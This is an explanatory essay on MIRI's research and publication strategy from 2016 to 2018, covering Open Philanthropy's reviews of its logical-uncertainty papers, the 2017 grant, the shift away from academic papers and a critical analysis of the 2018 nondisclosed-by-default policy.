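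The first outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", who was working on how to make decisions with limited computing power, saw no reason to think that its authors had picked the right properties to study. The paper guarantees that a claim's probability will eventually settle on some value. A person who has to decide soon needs to know how close the current estimate is to that value, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could tell them. The paper did not discuss running time, although its algorithm takes double-exponential time, which rules out all but the smallest cases. As a journal referee, the reviewer would also have asked for a comparison with older work on how a learner can identify a language from examples. After glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer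 was nonetheless enthusiastic about the general area.

Another reviewer of the same paper wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not, and Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power to answer a question that arises because computing power is limited.

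Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal methods of learning from evidence cannot be computed at all, so even an algorithm too slow to use was progress. MIRI also chose questions poorly suited to established methods because it expected to make more difference there. He said this was partly why the research was done at a nonprofit, since the problems are "often an awkward fit for academia". His reply concedes much of the reviewers' point, because computer scientists who care whether an algorithm can be run will rate such a paper lower however good its proofs are.

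The two advisers whose reviews of the HOL paper were published focused on its relevance to safety. Both expected future AI systems to rely mostly on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, so limits on what a system can prove about its own proofs would seldom matter. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work either. One adviser also suggested giving a program enough extra axioms to trust a fixed number of successors. Soares thought this treated only a symptom. MIRI wanted to know why its best models of reasoning failed when applied to themselves.

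The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that the paper described a powerful reasoner more than a safe one. A system that overlooks a pattern may be safe if it knows how unsure it is. Overconfidence is more dangerous, and a system could meet the paper's guarantee while claiming to be certain of something unproved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular way of training AI systems by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how well things will go, and then developed a version that fixes this. Soares liked that kind of research too, but expected the machine-learning field to do it without MIRI's help.

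In a published review of "Asymptotic Convergence", an adviser considered a better theoretical understanding of AI systems a fairly good reason to study logical uncertainty. But the adviser thought the paper left the real difficulty untouched, because it assumed that a forecaster who does well on short computations also does well on long ones.

Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought aligning a highly capable system would be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. Reading a handful of mathematical papers could not settle either question.

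### What MIRI had predicted

Before the outside reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave his probabilities that reviewers would consider each paper good, "meh" or bad.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two outside reviewers, neither impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two outside reviewers, both critical |
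| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Opinions varied widely; reviews unpublished |
| HOL paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | One outside reviewer, impressed |
| Grain of truth paper | 40% or more | – | – | Left out of the review |

He was right about the two preprints and too pessimistic about the HOL paper. He was also too confident that the papers were correct, having written that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws.

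In a note on method, which Soares printed as an appendix, Yudkowsky argued that a difficult MIRI proof is usually a sign that the researchers are confused and are grasping at complicated results to understand a problem slightly better. He thought the techniques that end up in a safe AI would probably have simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." By this standard, the paper the reviewers admired was not the best one.

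But this argument can excuse any bad review. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not the research had made real progress. If bad reviews were equally likely either way, they are not evidence of success or failure.

MIRI had a better complaint about the choice of papers. Soares had counted the two preprints as a single result and included "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" in his list of five. Open Philanthropy assessed the preprints separately and left out the grain of truth paper. According to Rob Bensinger, this was the only paper MIRI had submitted that its authors had tailored to publication and academic readers. Soares said only that it did not meet other criteria Open Philanthropy had. Open Philanthropy may have left it out because it built on an earlier paper that Christiano had co-written. Without this paper, which the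 UAI conference had accepted, the sample is weaker evidence of how well MIRI could write for academics when it tried.

### A gap in understanding, or weak research?

Soares and Bensinger defended the research on the Effective Altruism Forum that autumn. Soares admitted that the results in the two preprints were easy to get once someone was looking for them, and that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. He said the achievement was Scott Garrabrant's earlier insight that a good reasoner needs both abilities and that the obvious methods for achieving them conflict, so each preprint mattered mainly because of the other. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" had partly seen this, calling the conflict between the two approaches perhaps more interesting than the paper itself.

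Soares also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had misunderstood his forecasts. He had meant to warn that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability, but the staff took him to mean that the outside reviews would be poor evidence and the advisers' reviews would still be useful. He blamed himself for explaining the research badly to Dewey, who had asked questions such as what would go wrong in an AI whose designers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have said that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems by working back from specific failures. A summary that Dewey wrote midway through showed that many ideas had not got across.

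Gregory Lewis, who had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible accomplishments four and a half years earlier, was not persuaded. He thought it much more likely that MIRI was "barking up the wrong tree" or not doing much good research. He argued that a fairer hearing was hard to imagine, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent over 100 hours on the question, and the funder had brought in outside experts. If MIRI could not convince Dewey, Lewis thought, it had little chance of convincing the wider AI field. He also couldn't see why an organisation with a thin publication record would send a funder anything but its best papers by academic standards. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, though.

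Lewis's explanation fits the academics' reviews better than MIRI's does. The faults they found in the preprints include a gap in a proof, missing references and a lack of examples, which a reader can see without sharing MIRI's outlook. Lewis's explanation is less convincing for the advisers' doubts about safety, which depended on forecasts about future AI systems and on conversations that Soares said he had handled badly. It also can't cover logical induction, because none of the outside academics had read that work yet.

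### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than planned. First, it had made several other grants for AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. Second, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's work.

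The advisers had not changed their minds, and on balance their opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, though it now saw a much stronger case that the work had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. It added that it would not normally make such a grant on the basis of a single review. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the increase also depended on MIRI's ability to raise an equal amount from other donors, because the funder wanted to cover only about half the budget.

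Outsiders could not check this influential opinion. Early in 2018 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said they had asked for the reasoning behind it, and Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share either the reasoning or the reviewer's name. The commenter objected that a funder should consult a panel and invite competing proposals. One expert's enthusiasm is weaker evidence than agreement among several, and in the 2016 reviews two experts had differed widely over the same paper. Still, this expert had judged the finished version of MIRI's strongest result.

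The renewal also settled a bet. In 2016 Lewis had wagered $1,000 at even odds with the researcher Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis conceded, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity. Lewis said the outcome suggested that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

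## Why did academic papers lose priority between 2016 and 2018?

In August 2016 MIRI wanted to hold more events for academics and had a backlog of results to write up for them. By November 2018 Soares, its executive director, was putting little time into papers. MIRI changed gradually and gave several reasons. Advanced AI might arrive sooner than its staff had thought, other groups were persuading researchers to take the risk seriously, writing took time from research, and money was less scarce. Soares also thought the field of AI had no venue for the kind of result he cared about most. Nobody at MIRI cited rejected papers as a reason in these statements.

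### Two years of strategy statements

In its August 2016 plans, MIRI ranked ties to the wider research community third, after technical progress and hiring. It still intended to run more workshops for academics from various fields, and it was looking for researchers who could write up results for publication. Soares and Yudkowsky planned to split their time between research and explanatory writing. MIRI was also moving about half of its research effort to a new machine learning programme, which it had started partly to encourage people in that field to work on alignment.

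Two months later, Rob Bensinger told a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI definitely planned to publish more results in "top venues like UAI", the conference that had accepted the grain of truth paper. But he did not want publication to become a target. University researchers must publish or lose their jobs, and he thought a nonprofit that recreated this pressure would be better off inside a university. He thought logical induction was useful both as research and for attracting academic collaborators. Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors" seemed to him useful as research but not for outreach, and he said MIRI might revise it for publication at some point.

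The first large change came in April 2017, when MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that it would explore some new research directions privately, at least through late 2017, because it was unsure whether the results might also help people build more powerful AI. It promised to reconsider in the autumn. It also expected fewer new results from the research it still did in public.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
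|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about more capable successors | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Making systems tolerate errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying good goals | 1 | 2 | 1 |

He based the forecast on how many hours researchers would spend on each area and how easy he thought progress would be. Moving hours to the private directions would lower the scores, but so would the difficulty of repeating a success like logical induction.

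MIRI had also moved away from its plan for more academic workshops. It budgeted less for events in 2017 because it was holding more internal retreats and fewer gatherings like its 2015 summer workshops and 2016 colloquium series.

In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2017) said it hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers who could test ideas in code. It looked above all for programming ability and a commitment to MIRI's values. A year earlier, in a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI (2016) had given priority to people who wrote well and quickly, and had called technical writing a key bottleneck. The December post also named a narrower audience, the groups developing AI. MIRI was on good terms with most of them and wanted to share its insights so that they would choose designs they could understand and align. Because of high staff turnover,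 MIRI also gained fewer researchers in 2017 than it had budgeted for, which may have reduced its output.

In the November 2018 post that announced the nondisclosure policy, Nate Soares (2018) also wrote that he had found a solution to the original version of the "tiling" problem, which asks how an agent can build successors that it can trust to pursue the same goal. He said a paper about it would be out soon, then added "Or, at least, eventually" because he wasn't putting much time into papers. He meant to release this result, so secrecy does not explain the delay. MIRI was also encouraging its researchers to treat explanation as secondary in the work they still did publicly.

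### Shorter timelines and other people's outreach

By April 2017 MIRI's senior staff had shortened their "timelines", their estimates of how soon someone will build general-purpose AI (AGI) that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. They pointed to the money and talent entering the field, and to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which had gone from being no match for the weakest human professionals to dominating the best within a few months, without any major new idea. On average, research staff gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though they still disagreed among themselves.

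MIRI argued that if AGI was close, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field, so the existing ones would have more influence. It therefore aimed its outreach for 2017 mainly at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Papers suit a slower process, in which a student reads a result, writes a thesis on it and joins a laboratory years later. The possibility that AGI is close is therefore a good reason to talk to the laboratories directly, but a weaker reason to stop writing papers, because researchers there read them too.

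"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper from people at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford, proposed research on how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. After it came out, MIRI had already begun to spend less time on outreach to the wider AI community and more on researchers it knew at the leading laboratories. In the October 2016 session, MIRI explained that OpenAI was better placed to persuade sceptics that the long-run risk was serious. By a rough guess, MIRI staff were then spending one hour on outreach for every six on research.

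MIRI had planned since 2013 to leave most outreach to other groups. Its staff said in the same session that in 2014 and 2015 they had been less sure whether other groups would emerge to meet the growing demand. On this account, MIRI's engagement with academics in those years was partly a stopgap.

By 2018, Soares believed that a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI was outreach, though he gave no figures. He counted as outreach the work of technical researchers who chose their problems partly to draw others into the field. He thought MIRI's time was better spent on the central problems.

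Other groups could spread the general warning about AI, but they were unlikely to explain agent foundations to academics. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, including all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, most of whom were sceptical of agent foundations. In August 2016 MIRI wrote that without its efforts, the most long-term and poorly understood parts of the problem would be almost entirely neglected.

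### What writing cost, and who paid for it

In October 2016, Soares said that MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year was probably spending too much time writing up results and research proposals. He thought it had been important to get "Logical Induction" and the new machine-learning agenda right, but that MIRI could have written less, and faster. Administrative staff already formatted and submitted papers, so most of the remaining work fell to the researchers. They had revised the notation, terminology, proof techniques and theorem statements in "Logical Induction" over several drafts and had asked outsiders for comments.

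Six months later MIRI described writing more favorably. The time it took was one factor in the decision to keep exploratory work private, but MIRI added in a footnote that the benefits of the writing process and the resulting papers would often outweigh the time spent. In November 2018, however, Soares believed MIRI would reach the critical insights sooner if its researchers concentrated on new work and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He thought people underestimated how much attention researchers give to the way their work will look to others.

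Neither post includes an estimate of the hours involved, and Soares did not say what had changed his mind since 2017. The posts may differ partly because a colleague who had taken over much of MIRI's communications wrote the 2017 one, while crediting its ideas to Soares. Soares still thought that writing helps the writer, and said in 2018 that writing "Logical Induction" had made the researchers less confused. An internal report could provide that benefit too, but it would not attract the outside criticism that Muehlhauser had wanted in 2011.

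Soares kept meeting people who had read some of MIRI's papers, tried to infer the motivation for the research, and deeply misunderstood it. He concluded that readers were not getting much from what he wrote.

MIRI's finances also improved over these years. It fell short of its initial fundraising target in 2016 but recovered at the end of the year and raised $2.29 million in all, up from $1.58 million in 2015. By December 2017 MIRI had raised about $3.16 million for that year, including the first $1.25 million of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant. It now set its fundraising targets to maintain a year and a half of reserves instead of one year.

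This mattered for papers because Muehlhauser and Soares had both once cited donors' respect for peer review as a reason to write them. In 2018 Soares wrote that funding had become less of a bottleneck and that outreach no longer seemed to be MIRI's comparative advantage. Both changes made a policy of sharing less workable, though he still expected donors to find it harder to judge work they could not see. Money therefore did more to make this policy possible than to motivate it. It also cannot explain the April 2017 decision, which MIRI announced six months before Open Philanthropy awarded the larger grant.

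### No venue for becoming less confused

In a footnote to the 2018 post, Soares wrote that perhaps his main discomfort with academic publishing was that AI seemed to have no venue where researchers could report that they had become a little less confused about a question.

MIRI calls the aim of such work deconfusion. Soares defined it roughly as making it possible to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense by accident, and he used infinity as an example. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By 20, he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

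Soares saw logical induction in the same way. A few years earlier, MIRI's researchers could not have written down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. This excited him more than any algorithm or theorem in the paper. But conference referees have to assess the algorithm and theorems, so they judge the paper largely on what mattered less to him. He added that a clarifying idea usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it, which makes it hard to present as an impressive practical result. Yudkowsky had made a similar point before the 2016 review.

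In the footnote, Soares described a mismatch between what he wanted to report and what he thought AI venues reward, and the difficulty he expected as a result. He mentioned no submission, referee or rejection there, but he had some grounds for expecting difficulty. Before Open Philanthropy's outside reviews came in, he had predicted that they would resemble reviews MIRI had already received from IJCAI, a large general AI conference. He thought most readers of "Inductive Coherence" would find it well written and correct, but would doubt that the mathematics was hard and would not quite understand the problem or see any applications. He did not name the paper IJCAI had reviewed or say whether the conference accepted it.

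Soares's complaint applies better to the large AI conferences than to the whole field. An AAAI workshop had accepted "Corrigibility", whose main contribution, in Yudkowsky's view, was to state an open problem clearly. Soares also limited his complaint to AI, and some of MIRI's work was at least as much philosophy or logic.

Two years earlier, in the October 2016 session, Soares had attributed the poor fit to MIRI's own choices. He repeated that MIRI deliberately chose neglected problems, and added that it approached them from a different angle than the nearest research communities did. Philosophers who study decision theory usually ask which choice seems reasonable to the person making it. MIRI asked how someone could program a deterministic robot to solve the same problems reliably. That question does not fit well into the philosophers' long debate between causal and evidential decision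 theory. An organisation that selects its problems this way should expect trouble finding referees, whatever the merits of its results.

Soares ended the 2018 footnote with an apology, admitting that every MIRI paper he had written for academic publication did a bad job of explaining what had confused him and why the result was a sign of progress. That may account for some of the misunderstandings he complained about, since readers can hardly infer a motivation that he had played down to suit a venue. He could have fixed this regardless of venue by explaining the original confusion at length in a preprint.

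### Refusals and the 2016 review

MIRI's staff left few accounts of particular submissions in these years. Besides the IJCAI reviews, there is Soares's 2015 statement that journals had rejected a number of papers over their motivation. In October 2016, while MIRI was submitting "Logical Induction", one of its researchers was cautiously hopeful about how experts would receive it. The researcher gave a 70 per cent chance that, among machine-learning researchers who already valued AIXI, an idealised model of a perfect learning agent, at least 40 per cent would find the new work at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI after a couple of hours with it. The forecaster thought researchers with no interest in such ideal models probably wouldn't find it compelling.

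The clearest cases of papers that MIRI held back or put off are "Optimal Predictors" and the paper on tiling. For the first, Bensinger cited its limited value for outreach, and for the second, Soares cited how he was spending his time. Neither mentioned referees or earlier rejections, though those rejections may have made papers seem less worthwhile to both men.

Open Philanthropy's critical review is another possible cause, since it appeared in September 2016, shortly before MIRI began to change course. The documents do not show that it caused the change. Soares had predicted lukewarm reviews, so he learned little from their tone. MIRI at first planned to explain itself more. In his comments on the reviews, Soares promised blog posts about how MIRI chose its problems. The next month, MIRI used the exchange in a fundraising post to introduce how its approach differed from others. Bensinger's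 plan to publish in leading venues also came after the review. MIRI did not list the review among its reasons for the new strategy in April 2017, nor did Soares in 2018.

An indirect influence is possible. In October 2016, Soares's candidates for the year's biggest mistake included MIRI spending too much time writing and his own failure to explain its research to Open Philanthropy. The people who misunderstood MIRI's papers may have included the funder's staff and advisers. One expert's praise for "Logical Induction" has a clearer connection with the change. It helped bring the 2017 grant, which left MIRI with less need for papers to impress donors.

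## What did the nondisclosed-by-default policy say, and do its arguments hold?

On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares gave five reasons. Three (haste, the low value of half-formed ideas to outsiders, and focus) mainly support spending less time on writing, which does not require secrecy. The other two do support secrecy. Soares thought that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers think more freely when they can put off worrying about this. Both arguments are plausible, but he had little evidence for them.

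### The rule and the work it covered

Nate Soares wrote that when MIRI released a result under the policy, it would usually be because of "a specific anticipated safety upside". This is stricter than a rule against releasing dangerous results, because a harmless result with no clear safety benefit also stays internal. The policy applied to "most results", so it allowed exceptions. Soares did not say who would decide, how long a decision would take or what evidence would settle it.

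MIRI had worried about dangerous results before it adopted the policy. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing the result. The new policy made nondisclosure the default for results that nobody had examined yet.

The secrecy mainly concerned research MIRI had begun privately in 2017. That research grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had started its predecessor about three years before the announcement. Its most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation, the search for settings that make a system do well at a task. Most modern machine learning uses gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. This works for many tasks, but people can't easily tell how the finished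 network works. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable and produced systems people could understand and direct. It did not expect the new method to be as fast or efficient as gradient descent, and Soares warned that the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

MIRI was also looking for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and running experiments on alignment problems it considered deeper than any previously tried in software. Its researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose strict type system catches many errors before a program runs.

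Agent foundations research also continued, partly in public. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency", an overview of the field, in 2018, and MIRI's researchers kept posting results on forums. But MIRI reported that a larger share of its research that year was non-public than Garrabrant had expected when he forecast its progress. It then stopped registering such forecasts because it could not predict what it would disclose. A whole line of research could also be exempt from the policy. MIRI agreed with one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, that his work would be public by default.

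Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because it would give other researchers data on the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

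### Haste, half-formed ideas and focus

Soares said he was describing his thinking about the decision, without claiming that his reasons would persuade any rational person in his position. Each reason can still be tested separately.

The argument from haste is that AGI could cause a catastrophe and might arrive before anyone knows how to align it, so researchers shouldn't spend much time explaining their work. Soares also thought that much of the research had to happen in sequence, because some confusions couldn't be cleared up until others had been, and that the insights needed regularly come from small communities. On this view, helping many outsiders keep up would do little to speed the research.

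However, the announcement was also a recruitment pitch. Soares wrote that capable engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute, whereas the older research had needed a rare kind of mathematician. If more engineers would have sped up the work inside MIRI, publishing it would presumably have let some engineers elsewhere help too. Instead, they had to move to Berkeley to work on the projects that excited MIRI most.

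Soares used an example from the history of physics to argue that half-formed ideas have little value to most readers. Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism largely by intuition and recorded his findings in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in a few lines of mathematics. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most of MIRI's potential readers could likewise wait until its ideas were better developed.

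But Maxwell could not have waited, because, as Soares wrote, Maxwell worked out the mathematics by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, only a close colleague could have turned them into equations. The analogy is a good reason not to press rough work on busy people, but it does little to justify withholding that work from anyone who wants to read it.

The argument from focus is that researchers make better progress when they aren't constantly translating new ideas into other people's language. Soares pointed out that isolated people have often done early-stage science, and that many start-up founders like to work in secret at first. Ben Pace agreed in a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong post that linked to the announcement. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited his confidence in his own approach to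 three years of working alone in the 1940s. These are all examples of success, and neither Soares nor Pace considered how many isolated researchers failed.

An organisation could accept all three arguments and still put its rough notes online without explaining them. Donald Hobson suggested this in the same discussion, saying that MIRI should post material once it was confident that doing so was safe, and that dedicated readers would read "any rough scraps". The best reply is that an audience distracts researchers even when it gets only scraps, but Soares did not think the attention saved by having no audience was a major consideration by itself.

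### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares explained the risk of helping capabilities research with two examples from mathematics.

A computer normally stores a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic keeps track of these errors. If a program that stores four digits calculates the square root of 2, ordinary arithmetic gives 1.414, while interval arithmetic gives two bounds, 1.414 and 1.415, and the true value is certain to lie between them. Later steps use both bounds to calculate new ones. This makes the calculation slower, if anything, and the only reason to do it is to make sure that the error isn't larger than the user assumes.

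Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to make AI systems more reliable without making them more powerful, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible, especially once they became easy to explain.

Probability theory is different. By itself it can't recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Yet the theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. If MIRI's insights were like this, other people might use them to find new ways of making AI more powerful. Soares concluded only that it would be much less clear whether publishing them would do good, not that it would be harmful.

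He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had, because the ideas that follow from a discovery may appear five or ten years later. He therefore favoured caution and a delay, possibly a very long one.

The two examples show that either outcome is possible, but not how likely each is, and Soares offered no estimate. Probability theory, founded in the seventeenth century, also took until the 2010s to help computers become good at recognising photographs. In the meantime it did a great deal of good, including in safety engineering. Suppressing it because of its distant uses would have meant losing those benefits.

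### Useless now, dangerous later

Soares thought MIRI's results had no practical use for the people building AI, but he also thought it might be dangerous for those people to have them. These views are compatible because a theory that is useless to the average machine-learning researcher today may become useful after others have worked on it for years. Most practitioners also ignore an abstract theory until someone demonstrates that it works, but a few people looking for a new approach might see its potential early, and that could be enough to make it dangerous.

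The same reasoning applies to the benefits of publishing, though. If outsiders could spend ten years turning an idea into a more powerful AI system, they could also spend those years turning it into a safer one. To justify withholding the idea, Soares needed a reason to expect more harmful use than beneficial use, and he had one, since few people outside MIRI were working on its questions. He wrote that keeping results private would have felt like a much greater loss if the rest of the world had been as concerned about its own confusion as MIRI was. By contrast, a great many researchers would welcome a more powerful method. It is less clear whether secrecy is a good way to deal with this imbalance, because it also makes it harder for the small group working on MIRI's questions to grow.

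The worry that publishing would advance capabilities also fits badly with the argument that MIRI needed to hurry. If AGI is very close, a new theory has little time to influence how people build it, so publishing the theory is fairly safe. Publication is riskier if AGI is decades away, but then there is less need to hurry. The two reasons are strongest under different timelines, so a reader can't simply add them together. Soares recognised that the danger mattered less if AGI was near. He replied that MIRI's staff disagreed about when it would arrive, and that he would not feel comfortable with a plan that was safe only if it came soon.

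That is a sensible response to uncertainty. A more serious weakness is that almost any basic insight might prove useful one day, so MIRI cannot use that possibility alone to decide which results to keep private. Soares called many insights near alignment "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", but it is hard to see how anyone could prove an idea harmless when its consequences may take a decade to appear.

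### Having the idea first and checking it later

Soares's remaining reason was his belief that working in public led many of MIRI's researchers to avoid certain ideas. They knew that an alignment insight might also help capabilities research, and that working out whether it would took considerable effort, so they tended to shy away from any line of thought they had not already checked. Soares feared that they were avoiding a wide range of ideas, which might include most of the deep ones they were looking for.

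If researchers know that their ideas will stay private by default, they can develop an idea first and assess it only when someone wants to share it. Soares thought this helped even when the fear about an idea later turned out to be silly.

Soares's evidence was MIRI's experience with "closed" retreats and research rooms, where everyone knew that their ideas would not be shared, except perhaps after a long and irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely.

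This is self-report without a comparison group. People often think more freely away from their usual work, whether or not they promise secrecy. Soares also did not say how many retreats there were or whether they produced better results. A fairer test would have run similar retreats for similar groups, asked only some groups to promise secrecy, and had the ideas judged by people who didn't know which groups had promised. The researchers already believed their work might be dangerous, so the same promise would presumably do less for people without that fear.

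Experience in biosecurity gives the argument some support. In a comment on Bensinger's post, David Manheim wrote that he recognised the problem from that field, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack because they might give someone the idea. He said that keeping what one thinks separate from what one says had a real downside.

Even if privacy frees researchers' thinking as much as Soares believed, they only need it until someone has checked the idea. MIRI had already worked this way with logical induction in 2016. Freer thinking is a good argument for private notebooks and closed meetings, but a weaker one for withholding a result that someone has already checked and found harmless.

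### What the default changes

Whether a group publishes or withholds results by default matters mainly because checking them takes time, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose a group produces 100 results in a year. Five would help someone build more powerful AI and the other 95 are harmless, but nobody can be sure which are which without checking. Checking a result takes a day and is always accurate. The group has 20 days for checking.

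If the group publishes by default, it will check the 20 results that look most dangerous. Say this catches three of the five dangerous results. The group withholds those three and publishes the rest. If it withholds by default, it will check the 20 results that seem most useful to outsiders. Say one of these is dangerous. The group publishes the other 19 and withholds everything else.

| Default | Harmless results published | Dangerous results published | Harmless results withheld |
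|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 95 | 2 | 0 |
| Withhold | 19 | 0 | 76 |

Either way, 80 results go unchecked, and the default determines what happens to them. If the group withholds by default, it avoids publishing two dangerous results but also holds back 76 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if each dangerous result would do more harm than 38 harmless ones would do good. This condition is easy to accept for someone who thinks a single insight could bring a catastrophe noticeably closer, but probably not for someone who thinks hardly anyone reads theoretical papers.

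Under its rule, MIRI would release fewer results than the group in the example, because the rule usually requires a specific benefit to safety. If only eight of the 19 harmless results had one, MIRI would keep the other 11 internal. Withholding those 11 would prevent no harm if the checks were perfect, but Soares believed that nobody could reliably foresee where an insight would lead. If he was right, some results that pass a check may still be dangerous, and it makes sense to take that risk only for a definite benefit.

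### Admitted costs and readers' objections

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder.

- MIRI would have more trouble attracting and assessing researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's latest insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and from researchers in other places.
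- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money.
- Secrecy would itself have social costs and take time to administer.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. He hoped to make up for some of the lost recruits, for example through workshops for computer scientists, and he was not very worried about slowing other people's research. He thought MIRI would probably face the remaining drawbacks in full, but he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own research significantly.

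He admitted elsewhere in the announcement that delay had further drawbacks. The later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort finding it themselves. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, commented under Bensinger's post that MIRI's reasons for the policy were understandable and that it might do good, but that it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's insights.

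John_Maxwell replied that duplication could be useful. He described a practice he attributed to NASA, in which three independent teams write software to the same specification and the final system follows the majority when the programs disagree. Different teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, and different alignment groups might likewise miss different flaws. This is a fair argument for having several groups, but the NASA system works because someone compares the three programs, and groups that don't show each other their work can't catch each other's mistakes.

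John_Maxwell also gave a small example of the feedback MIRI stood to lose. He noticed that its researchers used "optimisation" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and changing the world to suit an agent's preferences. He thought the methods for these had little in common and that the shared word caused unnecessary confusion. This kind of criticism was useful to MIRI, whose stated purpose was to become less confused, and he could offer it because the announcement was public.

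Hobson was worried about future researchers, because he thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field. A young person who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, partly to find out whether they were suited to it. Soares's list covers recruitment, but mostly as choosing among people who are ready to collaborate. Workshops can find such people, but they are less able to replace several years of reading by someone MIRI has never heard of.

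Pace accepted part of this criticism. He thought withholding by default was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for an organisation focused entirely on research. That judgment depends on other groups doing the outreach, but those groups could not teach newcomers about work they had not seen.

Soares's list also leaves out what outsiders can learn from MIRI's failed research. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, calls MIRI's secrecy understandable but complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it did or didn't work. Under MIRI's rule, failed approaches can easily go unpublished because they seldom have an obvious safety benefit. Yet they may be among the safest things to release, and they could save another group a year's work.

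### The debate after 2018

A reader of Bensinger's post, rk, wondered how to act when unsure which of two views was right. One, which rk called the MIRI view, was that building AGI and making it safe both require fundamental insights, so researchers should share such insights cautiously. The other, which rk associated with Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was that people might build AGI with existing methods and no fundamental insights. rk thought people could support both by keeping the theory quiet and working openly on the safety of existing methods.

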